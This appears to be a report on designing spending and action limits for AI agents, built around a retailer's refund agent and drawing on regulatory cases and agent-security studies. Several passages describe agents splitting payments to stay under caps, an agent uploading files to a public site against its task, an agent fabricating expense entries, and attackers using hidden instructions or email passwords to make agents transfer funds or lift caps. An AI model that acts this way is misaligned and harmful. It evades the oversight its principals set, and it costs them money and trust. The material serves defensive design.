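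After the warning, the enforcement point can throttle the agent, or slow it down. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends this for agents' running costs. It suggests setting budgets per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, checking them before each call, and slowing the agent as a budget runs low. AWS uses throttling for sustained heavy use and a cutoff for a single session that has run out of control, such as one stuck in a loop.

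If the retailer allowed one refund every ten minutes after the warning, a faulty agent could pay out at most $1,500 an hour. If the supervisor took another three hours to respond, the loss would be about $7,000 instead of $12,000. Honest customers would also have to queue during those hours, so a throttle this tight makes sense only if false warnings are rare.

### The SEC's market access rule

Regulators have required hard limits on automated trading for years. The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. As the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets it out, a broker must have controls reasonably designed to:

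- reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, either singly or over a short period, or because they seem to be duplicates.

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

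The rule contains no figures. The SEC expects a broker to look into each customer's business, finances and trading patterns before setting a limit, to document the decision, and to keep checking that the limit is still right. In effect, the broker has to use both methods, judging what loss is bearable from the customer's finances and what honest use looks like from their trading patterns.

A broker may divide a customer's limit among several exchanges. For example, it can split a $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but it can't raise one exchange's share just because the others are unused. Orders count towards the limit when the customer enters them, even if they never lead to a trade. Since some customers cancel most of their orders, a broker may count an order at less than its full value if it has a reasonable model of how often such orders go through. It must keep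 checking the model's accuracy.

The SEC brought its first case under the market access rule against Knight Capital, whose $2 million position limit couldn't stop an order. The SEC also criticised Knight's annual review, which mostly listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't cover what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing some other trading rules, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that this would make only conforming changes to the market access rule.

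### Why people raise limits after refusals

A carefully chosen limit can still fail if people raise it whenever it blocks something. The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014) describes how this happened. Morgan Stanley had given Rochdale, a small broker, a standard starting limit of $200 million a day. On 25 October 2012, a Rochdale employee began buying Apple shares through the bank, saying they were for a customer. The customer had supposedly asked for 1,625 shares, but the employee bought 1,625,000 in total, hoping to share in the profit if the price rose.

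Morgan Stanley's staff raised the limit to $500 million at 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at 3:23 p.m. The fraudster hadn't asked for either increase and didn't know he was near a limit. The bank's own account representative requested them after checking with him that the orders weren't a mistake, and a supervisor sitting nearby agreed after a brief conversation. Both times, they recorded the reason as "trading style", an option in a drop-down menu. Staff also released 20 warnings about individual orders, each within seconds. The bank could not produce any record of ever refusing to raise such a limit for a customer whose order exceeded it.

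Apple's price fell, and Rochdale lost about $5.3 million and later closed. Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Its written procedures contained no criteria for deciding whether to raise a limit, and one of the supervisors who confirmed the increases thought the limits were mainly meant to catch typing errors.

The staff's behaviour is understandable because a refusal annoys a customer immediately, while the loss it might prevent is uncertain, and most refusals are false alarms. With a $12,000 cap, the retailer's supervisor would see false alarms on about 50 days a year. If a real fault occurs once every two years, that makes about 100 days of false alarms for each real fault, and by then the supervisor has probably learned to raise the cap without checking. This is a good reason not to set a cap too close to normal demand, even when a lower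 cap looks safer.

Staff can override a soft limit even more easily. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking regulator, describes a trader at Citigroup who meant to sell $58 million of shares in May 2022 but entered $444 billion. The system produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. Only 65 were hard blocks, and the trader overrode the rest without having to read them all. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake, about 15 minutes after entering the order.

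A hard limit on the order's total value would have stopped it. Citigroup's New York desk had such a limit, but the London desk did not. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion for each company's shares, which the bank later cut to $250 million. In an earlier period of about a year, traders had changed a maximum-size limit on another of the bank's systems about 985 times without the required approval, because they didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit.

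FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists similar failures, including temporary limit increases that firms never reversed. It recommends a set process for requesting and approving increases, and controls that automatically restore the old limit. The retailer could require approval from someone who doesn't deal with customers, and have every increase expire at midnight.

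Mohammadi suggests leaving the limit unchanged and giving the approver a separate allowance for exceptions, so that the extra risk shows up as someone's decision. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 exceptions per period let 93% of purchases through after a wave of demand had used up the budget. The exceptions added $75,000 of exposure, all of it recorded.

### Setting limits by measured performance

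So far the numbers have depended on the retailer's finances and customers, not on how good the agent is. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, recommend basing each model's spending authority on how well it performs in tests. They gave 12 models a small budget and 80 tasks that involved buying data, such as finding share prices to value a company. The sellers were simulated, but the payments were real transfers of a digital dollar. Some sellers set traps, such as asking the agent to pay again for data it had already bought. Software compared each payment with the seller's quote, what the seller delivered and the agent's expense report.

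The models differed widely:

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a payment or budget error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | 98.8% each | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.5% each | none |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 32.5% |

A model's performance is hard to predict from its maker. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for the same data, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Across all the models, agents paid again in 52 of 108 such cases.

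A budget cap would have missed many of these errors. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, Sonnet paid a tenth of a cent twice for the same document and spent 1.3 cents in total. Opus avoided this mistake by refusing the second charge, but it spent more, 2.2 cents, because it bought the document elsewhere for one cent. Chen and colleagues therefore also recommend checking receipts and list prices before each payment.

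They also gave the models 76 financial research questions and estimated that between $21.00 and $70.80 of every $100 spent was wasted. This isn't an estimate of losses to dishonest sellers. For Claude Fable 5.2, which wasted the least, over $19 of the $21 went to running the model on research answers that didn't earn full marks.

The benchmark is a reasonable way to choose between models but weak evidence for a high limit. Each model did each task only once, with tiny budgets, and the researchers work for BlockRun, whose service they used to test the models. Even a model with no payment errors in 80 tasks could have a true error rate of almost 4%. At 200 refunds a day, that would mean seven or eight mistakes.

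A lower error rate doesn't reduce the most the retailer can lose, because a fault can still cause losses up to the caps. The retailer can use test results to decide how far below its ceiling an agent should start, and to rule out a model like GPT-6 Luna. But it should still set the ceiling according to how much it can afford to lose.

### Harms with no price

The refund agent also emails customers, and a faulty email might reveal one customer's address to another. The retailer can't readily put a money figure on that harm, but it can still count emails and use both methods. The agent emails about 200 customers a day, so working from below gives a cap of around 250, which would rarely block a legitimate email. Working from above, the retailer asks how many mistakes its staff could put right. If they could phone 60 customers a day to apologise and explain, the retailer could bear 60 faulty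 emails a day. That is well below 200, so the retailer again has to change something else, for example by holding emails for an hour before sending them.

The count should cover the people or records affected, not the commands. One email to a mailing list can reach 40,000 people, and a single command can delete a whole database, like the one Replit's agent deleted.

Each kind of harm also needs its own cap. If the retailer priced an email at $20 and charged it to the refund budget, an agent that had paid no refunds that day could send 600 emails. Mohammadi proposes counting harms such as lost data and lost money separately when they have no common unit, but didn't test this. The same design treats an action it can't classify as the most harmful kind it might be, which is a sensible default for deletions too.

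For some harms, even one case is serious, and the principal has to think in terms of probability. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the number of attempts, K, that an agent may make at a task. Let e be the chance that one attempt causes the harm, h the chance that an attempt ends the task for any reason (success, the harm itself, or someone stopping the agent), and ε the highest overall chance of harm that the principal will accept:

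```
K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down
```

Suppose the refund agent is searching for a customer's missing order. Each search has a 1 in 1,000 chance (e) of exposing another customer's data and a 5% chance (h) of ending the task. With no limit on searches, the overall chance of exposure is e/h, or 2%. To keep it below 1%, the retailer should allow at most 13 searches. No limit is necessary if the highest overall chance the retailer will accept (ε) is at least e/h.

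The formula assumes that the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, which may not hold if an agent takes more risks after repeated failures. The retailer also has to know e, which takes a lot of testing. It would need about 3,000 searches without an exposure to be reasonably confident that e is below 1 in 1,000. A retailer without that record could set the cap at the number of searches that honest cases usually need and pass any case that needs more to a person.

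## How do many small actions add up to harm that no cap stops?

Every cap applies to something specific, such as one refund, one day or one agent. A loss spread over enough refunds, days or agents can stay within all the caps and still be far larger than the retailer meant to risk.

### How a total gets past a per-action cap

If the refund agent had only its $250 per-action cap, it could pay out $12,000 in 48 refunds and $100,000 in 400. With enough refunds it could reach any total, so a per-action cap alone doesn't limit the total loss.

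Lowering the cap on each refund only increases the number of refunds needed to reach the same total. With a $50 cap, the agent would need 240 refunds to pay out $12,000, and it already handles about 200 on an ordinary day.

A per-action cap restrains people better than software, because an agent can make hundreds of requests as easily as one. An employee stealing $100,000 in $250 refunds would have to fill in 400 forms, and each one would give a colleague another chance to notice.

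Limiting the number of refunds as well as their size does give a bound, and the retailer's cumulative cap gives a lower one, $12,000 a day. But a cumulative cap covers only the payments that its counter includes, and only for one period. The most that can go out is therefore:

```
cap × number of separate counters × number of periods before someone notices
```

Five agents, each capped at $12,000 a day, can together pay out $60,000 in a day, or $420,000 if nobody notices for a week.

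Many payment systems treat each transaction separately. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents pay each other on blockchains, points out that when an agent pays by card through a service such as Mastercard Agent Pay, the card network authorises each payment independently. The bank that issued the card may still track the total spent, but a principal should check that someone does.

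### Ways around a cumulative cap

A total can spread past a cumulative cap in several directions. Each row below assumes that the retailer has the limit in the middle column and no other that would catch the payments:

| Spread over | Limit that nobody breaks | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Time | $12,000 in any 24 hours | ten false refunds of $40 a day cost $146,000 in a year |
| Recipients | $500 a month for each customer | 100 invented customers collect $50,000 a month |
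| Accounts | $12,000 a day from each payment account | with one account for cards and another for bank transfers, $24,000 leaves in a day |
| Tools | $12,000 a day in refunds | the agent also gives out store credit, which the cap doesn't count |
| Credentials | $12,000 a day for each access key | the agent switches to a new key, and the total starts again from zero |
| Sub-agents | $12,000 a day for each agent | five agents pay out $60,000 in a day |

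A loss spread over time is probably the hardest kind to prevent with a cap. The retailer's honest refunds typically vary by about $1,000 from day to day, so an extra $400 a day would hardly show. Any daily cap low enough to stop it would also block many honest refunds.

The retailer could end up with five separate caps without anyone deciding to take more risk. Suppose it adds four copies of the refund agent before Christmas, and a developer copies the settings file for each one. Even if legitimate refunds double to $20,000 a day, each agent pays out only about $4,000, a third of its cap. The cap in each file is still $12,000, but the five agents together can now pay out up to $60,000 a day.

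PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes payment cards that companies are designing for agents, some for a single transaction and some for a recurring budget. A single-transaction card with a $250 limit caps one purchase, not the agent's total spending, so a company that issues such cards also has to limit how many the agent can request.

One approval can turn into many payments. In an example from *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency wallets, someone asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription for at most $25 by Friday. The wallet displays the right seller, amount and date, and the person's software signs. But the code that later uses the signature determines what it permits, and that code can let whoever holds the signature make a sequence of transfers. The study concludes that a signature can stay within the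 person's instruction only if it fixes who gets paid, the most they can take in total, and when the permission ends. A cap enforced by counting signatures would count all the transfers as one action.

### AIP: a budget that keeps no balance

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a way for agents to prove what they are allowed to do when they pass work to one another. The person who starts a task signs a credential that lists the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry time. An agent that delegates part of the task adds a signed entry for the sub-agent. This entry can narrow the permissions but not widen them. Each tool checks all the signatures and limits before it acts.

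In one of Prakash's examples, a person gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5, and that agent gives a research agent a credential to spend $1. The software checks that $1 is no more than $5, but it doesn't subtract the $1 from the coordinating agent's budget. The coordinating agent could therefore issue valid $1 credentials to 100 sub-agents, which together would permit $100 of spending.

A single sub-agent could also go over its own $1, because the tool that checks the credential keeps no record of earlier spending. Prakash acknowledges that the budgets are ceilings for each credential, not running balances, and that the software running the agents has to enforce the total. AIP limits how many times agents can pass a task down the chain (three by default), but an agent can delegate to any number of sub-agents at the same level. When an agent finishes, it can choose to record what it spent,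 but by default nobody else confirms the figure.

The design is reasonable because a tool can check a credential without contacting a central server, in about 0.05 milliseconds in the faster version. A running balance needs a shared record that every tool consults and updates. But a principal who reads "budget" in the credential may mistake it for a cumulative cap.

Prakash tested AIP with 600 attacks of six kinds, including forged and expired credentials, and AIP rejected them all. None of the attacks split spending across several valid credentials, so the test doesn't show whether AIP would stop that. The design also doesn't aim to stop sub-agents that collude within their permissions.

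According to a commentary in Fortune (2026) on payment rules for agents, any authority an agent passes to another must stay within the original limit. Each of the 100 sub-agents in the example satisfies that rule individually, so to be useful the rule has to limit their combined spending. Sikaroudi's Concordat library does this by deducting each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's.

### Accidents

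A large total often builds up by accident, as it did in the accounting agent's loop and as it does when a retry pays the same refund twice.

A badly designed limit can also keep resetting itself. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, retells how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, gave an agent a prepaid wallet for its model usage that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Over a weekend, the agent used up one refill and started on the next. Jenkins wasn't much bothered because he thought the agent's work was worth an occasional surprise charge. But the $1,000 only determined how often the wallet charged his card, so the agent could have gone through any number of refills.

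An accident can also produce actions that look normal one by one. An article on DZone, a website for programmers, describes an agent that processed expense receipts at an unnamed company. When it couldn't read a faded or handwritten receipt, it filled in a plausible restaurant and address. The finance department noticed after three weeks, when the agent had made 340 false entries totaling just over $47,000. This is one anecdote, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen, but a cap might have helped little here because the entries averaged only $138 each, at about 16 a day.

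If the refund agent made the same mistake, each false refund would fall under its $250 cap, and together they would use little of its hourly limit. They would add about $2,200 a day, enough to push the day's total to the $12,000 cap on many days. But the cap would then block false and valid refunds alike, and most of those blocked would be valid because valid refunds are far more common.

### Agents that work around a cap

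An agent may also split a payment on purpose when a cap prevents it from finishing its task. Suppose a $310 refund is refused, so the agent pays $250 and then $60. The retailer loses nothing if the customer was owed $310, but the refund skips the supervisor review that the cap would have triggered. If the agent had misread the order and the customer was owed only $31, nobody would catch the mistake.

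No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to document an agent splitting payments on its own initiative to stay below a cap. The closest case is in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which cites a disclosure by OpenAI. During training, an agent's collaborators couldn't open a workbook stored on its computer, so the agent uploaded the file to a public file-sharing site, even though the task called for local files. The agent got around an obstacle in a way its developers hadn't asked for, but it faced no numeric limit and didn't split anything.

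The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because companies may have had such cases without noticing. A split refund appears in the log as two ordinary refunds, and a customer who received the right amount has no reason to complain. Until there is better evidence, the retailer should treat deliberate splitting by its own agent as plausible but not assume it is common.

### Manipulation by outsiders

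A fraudster has a clearer reason to split a refund request. If the agent refuses a $1,000 refund, the obvious next step is to ask for four smaller ones, perhaps through different customer accounts.

The fraudster first needs to know the cap, which takes little effort to find. Someone who knows it is below $1,000 can ask for $500, then $250 or $750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range until, after seven attempts, they know the cap to within $8. The agent may even reveal the cap if a refusal names it, unless the retailer has told the agent not to pass it on.

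The large payment losses in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* were single transfers. In one, an attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a Morse code message that hid a payment instruction. Grok passed the instruction to a bot with access to a cryptocurrency wallet, and the bot sent the attacker about $150,000. In the other, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent everything it held, which its operator valued at about $450,000. The operator reported the transfer as an error.

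A modest per-action cap would have stopped both transfers. The attacker would have needed 600 payments to take $150,000 under a $250 cap. So the known cases may involve little splitting partly because the agents had no caps that made it necessary. Attackers will probably start splitting payments as caps become common.

Attackers may also target the cap itself. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten models researchers tested lifted users' spending caps when the models could read the one-time passwords in the users' email.

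The cause affects how large the total can become. An agent that splits a payment to finish a task normally stops once the customer has been paid, so the size of the task limits the total. A loop or a fraudster keeps going until stopped by a cap or a person.

### A test with a daily limit of 500

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, tested which kinds of check catch an agent that splits a large transfer into smaller ones. They simulated a payment system in which an agent could transfer at most 500 units a day. Its instructions were to push the total towards 600 and to try several smaller transfers if a single one was refused. In one run, the agent sent 350 units and then tried to send 250. Each amount is below 500, but they add up to 600.

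There were 30 splitting tasks of this kind. In another 30 tasks, the agent had to make a single payment of 600 and could try to raise the limit or its own privileges. A further 30 were harmless payments. The researchers compared three checks:

- **Stateless rules** judged each request alone.
- **A language model** acted as a judge and decided whether to allow the request.
- **A running-total check** added up the transfers and refused any that would take the total above 500. It also refused to let the agent change the limit without a privilege level of 10, and the agent's level was 1.

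The table gives the share of the 60 attacks that each check blocked, with different models acting as the agent:

| Agent's model | Stateless rules | Model as judge | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no valid runs, so it has no scores. The only wrongful refusals came in the GPT-5.4 runs, where the judge refused two of the 30 harmless payments (6.7%).

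The published scores combine the two kinds of attack. But for four of the five models, the stateless rules blocked exactly half of the attacks, as they would if they stopped every attempt to change the rules and missed every split transfer. The high score with Gemini is harder to explain. Stateless rules can't add up transfers, so perhaps Gemini mostly made requests that each broke a rule on their own.

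The judge was unreliable, blocking 43% of attacks with one model and all of them with another. It was also slow, averaging about 15 seconds per decision, while the running-total check took less than half a millisecond. A customer might not mind waiting 15 seconds for a refund, but the judge's unreliability makes it a poor substitute for the running-total check.

The running-total check's perfect score is unsurprising, because the experiment counted a split as an attack if it took the total above 500, and the check refused anything that took the total above 500. The experiment also had only one agent and one total. It tested splitting a payment into several transfers, but not spreading it over several days, accounts or sub-agents, where keeping a separate running total for each one would miss the attack.

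The agents were told to split, so the results show what each check misses but not how often an agent would split without such instructions. Wu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations of how the checks work, not measurements of real-world security.

### Splitting bank deposits

People have long split transactions to stay below a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and some customers avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. This is called structuring, and it has been a federal crime since 1986. Banks must also add up the cash they know one person has deposited in a day, so customers who want to avoid a report spread their deposits across several days, banks or helpers.

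*Ratzlaf v. United States*, a 1994 US Supreme Court decision, describes an unusually open example. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report the cash but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to accompany him to nearby banks. Ratzlaf bought one cheque at each bank, each for less than $10,000.

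His total at each bank was below the threshold, and no bank had a record of what he had bought from the others. The retailer's five agents would have the same problem if each counted only its own refunds.

The Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but structuring still requires an intention to avoid the report. A shopkeeper who deposits $8,000 in takings every day breaks no law, although the deposits may look much like those of someone who is hiding $40,000. The amounts and times available to an enforcement point likewise don't show whether two refunds to one customer are two honest returns or one refund split to stay under a cap.

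### Citigroup's sale in slices

In Citigroup's 2022 trading error, the bank split the order as part of its normal process. According to 2024 notices from two UK regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the $444 billion order that the trader had entered by mistake. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day.

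Traders use such algorithms because selling a large holding at once would push the price down. But once the algorithm has divided an order, a check on each slice may find nothing unusual, even if the whole order is thousands of times too large.

Splitting the order also limited the damage, because the trader could cancel the rest before it was sold. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received. Spreading a harmful total over time gives people a chance to stop it, as long as someone is watching the total. The two regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million.

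### Harms that exceed the sum of their parts

A running total correctly measures the loss from mistaken refunds, because two refunds of $100 cost the same as one of $200. Some other harms don't add up this way, and even a perfect running total would miss them.

Disclosing personal information is an example. Suppose the retailer has 400,000 customers and publishes anonymous product reviews. Someone wants to know who wrote a critical one, and gets three facts about the reviewer out of the refund agent in separate chats:

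| Fact | Share of customers it fits | Customers left if this is the only fact | Customers left after combining it with the facts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| postcode | 1 in 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| bought a particular pushchair | 1 in 50 | 8,000 | about 4 |
| birth month | 1 in 12 | about 33,000 | probably only the reviewer |

The birth month reveals almost nothing by itself, but combined with the other two facts it probably identifies the reviewer. If the three facts are independent, the chance that no other customer fits all three is about 72%. The harm from each disclosure therefore depends on what the agent has already revealed, possibly to someone using a different name.

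Yes-or-no answers can identify a person if there are enough of them. One answer that halves the number of possible customers seems harmless, but 19 such answers could single out one person among 400,000. Combining a few personal details can also identify people in real populations. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode could uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle's 2006 estimate was 63%.

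A cap on the number of facts would be hard to set, because some facts reveal much more than others. A limit of three per customer would have allowed the reviewer to be identified, and a limit of one would prevent the agent from confirming both an address and an order number.

Two permitted actions can be enough to cause harm. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave an agent running on Kimi K2.5 access to a simulated company's internal network and to the public internet, and told it to send confidential data outside without approval. The agent was allowed to read the data on the internal network and to switch to the public internet, but by reading first and then switching, it could carry the data out. Capping the number of reads or switches would not prevent this, because one of each is enough.

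The researchers' check instead recorded whether the agent had read confidential data and, once it had, blocked it from switching to the public internet. The agent tried various ways around the block and gave up after 12 rounds, describing its position as "a catch-22". The check worked because the researchers had foreseen that combination of actions. As they acknowledge, their method proves only that an agent hasn't broken the rules someone wrote down, so an agent could still cause harm through a combination nobody had foreseen.

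The same number of actions can also do more harm when they all affect one person. If the refund agent sent all 200 of its daily emails to the same customer, a cap of 250 emails a day would allow every one of them.

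## What limits the damage from many small actions?

The strongest protection against a large loss being split into many small actions is a single cap on the running total of everything the principal can lose, because splitting a loss doesn't change its total. Grouping related actions, delaying them and looking for suspicious patterns can catch some of the harm that stays below the cap, but less reliably.

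### One running total for the principal

Suppose the retailer's five Christmas agents share one running total, T, which starts at zero and has a daily cap of B. The enforcement point allows a refund of x dollars only if T + x is at most B, and it adds x to T in the same step so that two refunds can't use the same allowance. The rule applies regardless of which agent made the request, which access key it used and how many refunds came before, so a fraudster can't get past the cap by varying them. If B is $24,000, the agents can pay out at most that much a day, whether in 96 refunds of $250 or 480 of $50.

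That is less than half of the $60,000 that the copied settings files allowed. It is still double the usual cap, because legitimate refunds double at Christmas, but this time someone has decided to take the extra risk.

In Mohammadi's simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each agent at first had only its own limits, a cap on each purchase and a rate limit. The group exceeded its owner's $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that amount on average. The same limits were safe with ten agents, but with 1,000 the loss reached 48 times the tolerance. A shared limit on the agents' combined total kept the loss within the tolerance in every run. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the cap, the separate limits let all of it through, while the shared limit stopped it at $459,000 however small the pieces were. The shared limit let through more than $250,000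 because the software counts only about half of each amount as a likely loss.

Showing the agents the total isn't enough. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave teams of three agents a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. The agents ran on GPT-6 Sol, with five runs of each version:

| How the team shared the limit | Runs over the limit | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|
| No shared count | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
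| The agents could see a live count | 4 of 5 | 29 (median) |
| Software refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 |
| Separate quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

The live count led agents to use fewer commands, but most teams still exceeded the limit. Refusing the extra commands didn't reduce the teams' average progress on the task, though five runs are too few to rule out a small drop.

### What the guarantee depends on

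Every action that can cause the loss, including issuing store credit, has to go through the enforcement point and count towards the same total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for agents that hand work to one another, but the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that has its own credentials for the payment service.

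The total must also count the actions that need limiting. In an earlier set of 27 runs, Heng's guard made no difference because it counted ledger entries, which the task already limited, while the teams issued up to 67 commands against a limit of 20.

Splitting an action into smaller ones must not reduce the total amount counted. If the retailer ignored refunds below $5 to keep its records short, the agent could pay out any sum in refunds of $4.99. Wrong labels can also cause undercounting. When the attackers in Mohammadi's simulation passed off final transfers as refundable ones, which count for less, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

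Keeping payments with no reply in the total matters even more when agents share a budget. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a principal authorises two payments, one for each of two agents. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats A as failed and returns its allowance. B spends that too. A's payment then goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

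Finally, the servers that enforce the cap must be able to reach the shared total. If two of them lose contact when $250 is left, neither can check whether the other has spent it. Zhu and Wang show that no design can safely let both spend the same money. The retailer can refuse refunds until the connection returns, or give each server a share of the cap beforehand.

The principal takes each such share, called a sub-budget, out of the total. An agent that crashes and restarts under a new name must not receive another sub-budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a design that protects agents against attacks on their budgets. The software permanently records each grant under the task it was for, so retries, restarts and new names don't create extra allowance.

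Sub-budgets are safe but leave money unused when it is needed. If the retailer divided $24,000 equally among its five agents, each could refund up to $4,800 a day, and its legitimate refunds would average $4,000 a day. On about two days in five, at least one agent would run out, usually while others still had money. With a single shared budget, legitimate refunds would use up the $24,000 on only about one day in 300.

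### When one faulty agent uses up the total

If the total is undivided, one faulty agent can spend all of it. An agent issuing 40 refunds an hour at $250 each would do so in less than three hours, and the other four agents would then have to turn honest customers away. An attacker who can't steal more than the cap could also use it up deliberately to disrupt the business.

The retailer can reduce this problem by giving each agent a limit within the shared total. These limits may add up to more than the total, since the total still applies. For example, a $6,000 limit would almost never block an agent that was working properly. A faulty agent that used all $6,000 would leave $18,000 for the other four, which need about $16,000 between them. Mohammadi tested a similar arrangement with one rogue group of agents. An innocent group completed 48% of its work under a single total, and 89% when a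 sub-budget of 60% of the total was added. In the split-transfer attack, limiting each agent to 5% of the total cut the amount moved from $459,000 to $200,000.

Halting all the agents may also be the right response. The retailer's five agents use the same model and instructions, so a fault in one may well be present in the others. Mohammadi examined public test records in which many agents encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action. These were deliberate attacks in a benchmark, so the results don't show how often real agents fail together. They are still a good reason to pause the other four agents until someone knows what went wrong with the first.

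Delaying a refund also does the retailer less harm than paying a fraudster, because the customer can still get the refund tomorrow, whereas money paid to a fraudster is probably gone. The retailer should therefore keep the shared total and add a limit for each agent. For agents that restart crashed services, a halt could do more harm than the fault, so their owner might want a separate reserve for emergencies.

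### Grouping related actions

A shared total of $12,000 doesn't stop the agent from splitting a $310 refund into $250 and $60 to avoid a supervisor, because $310 is a small part of that total. The enforcement point can catch this by adding up all the refunds for one return number and comparing the sum with the $250 cap. The $60 payment would bring the sum to $310, so the case would go to the supervisor.

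Financial regulators use the same method. EU rules generally require businesses such as banks to check an occasional customer's identity once a transaction reaches €10,000, and a customer could avoid the check by splitting the transaction into smaller ones. *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), from the EU's anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA), sets out how businesses should recognise linked transactions. The proposed criteria, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Criteria for identifying linked transactions*, include payments by the same person, by family members or by customers acting together, payments for the same purchase, and payments made through the same digital infrastructure. Currency exchanges and money-transfer firms would have to consider transactions over a rolling month.

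AMLA stresses that meeting one of these criteria doesn't automatically link two transactions. Flatmates share an internet connection, for example, without spending each other's money. The retailer faces the same choice between narrow and wide groups:

| Refunds grouped by | What it catches | What it misses | Honest refunds it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| return number | one refund split into several | false claims on several returns | almost none |
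| customer's card | many claims paid to one card | a fraudster with many cards | those of someone who returns a lot |
| delivery address | invented customers at one address | a fraudster with many addresses | those of flatmates or colleagues |
| original request | one job divided among sub-agents | separate requests with the same aim | those in a large but genuine job |

The retailer could refuse refunds that exceed the limit for a return number, and send those that exceed the limit for an address to a person for review. It also has to assign each refund to the right group. If one person has accounts under two email addresses, their refunds count towards two separate customer limits. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), which classifies the ways permitted steps can add up to a breach, makes the same point about running totals that span several sessions.

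Grouping actions by original request also works for harm other than lost money. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway between agents and a company's data. A person approves a task with a limit on how many distinct facts it may receive, and the gateway keeps one count for the agent and all its sub-agents. Splitting, repeating or delegating a query therefore doesn't raise the limit. For example, a query that returns the ID and amount for three records counts as six values. If a sub-agent then asks for the same IDs and amounts separately, the gateway counts no new values, because the task has already received them.

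This limits what the gateway releases, but not what someone can work out from it. With the default allowances, an agent could find an unknown 64-bit number by asking 64 questions of the form "is it above this value?". The gateway also took 22 to 144 times as long as a direct query, and it supported only 55% of 40 test queries written by language models. A company would probably want it only for sensitive data.

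### Delays and holds

A system can hold refunds only once their running total gets high, which avoids delaying every customer by a day. *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2025) describes a hold of this kind that Singapore's main retail banks now use for accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital transfer would bring the total withdrawn over 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank holds it for 24 hours or rejects it, and does the same with every later transfer. If a thief took S$5,000 at a time from an account with S$100,000, the bank would hold or reject the eleventh transfer.

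The customer can cancel a held transfer; otherwise, the bank releases the money after 24 hours. Standing instructions and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt, but the rule has still annoyed honest customers, some of whom wrote to *The Straits Times* about delays. Fintech News Singapore reports that banks also hold transfers to a customer's own account elsewhere, because they can't verify who owns it. The association credits the banks' security measures with preventing S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of 2025, before this hold began, so that figure doesn't include any savings from the hold.

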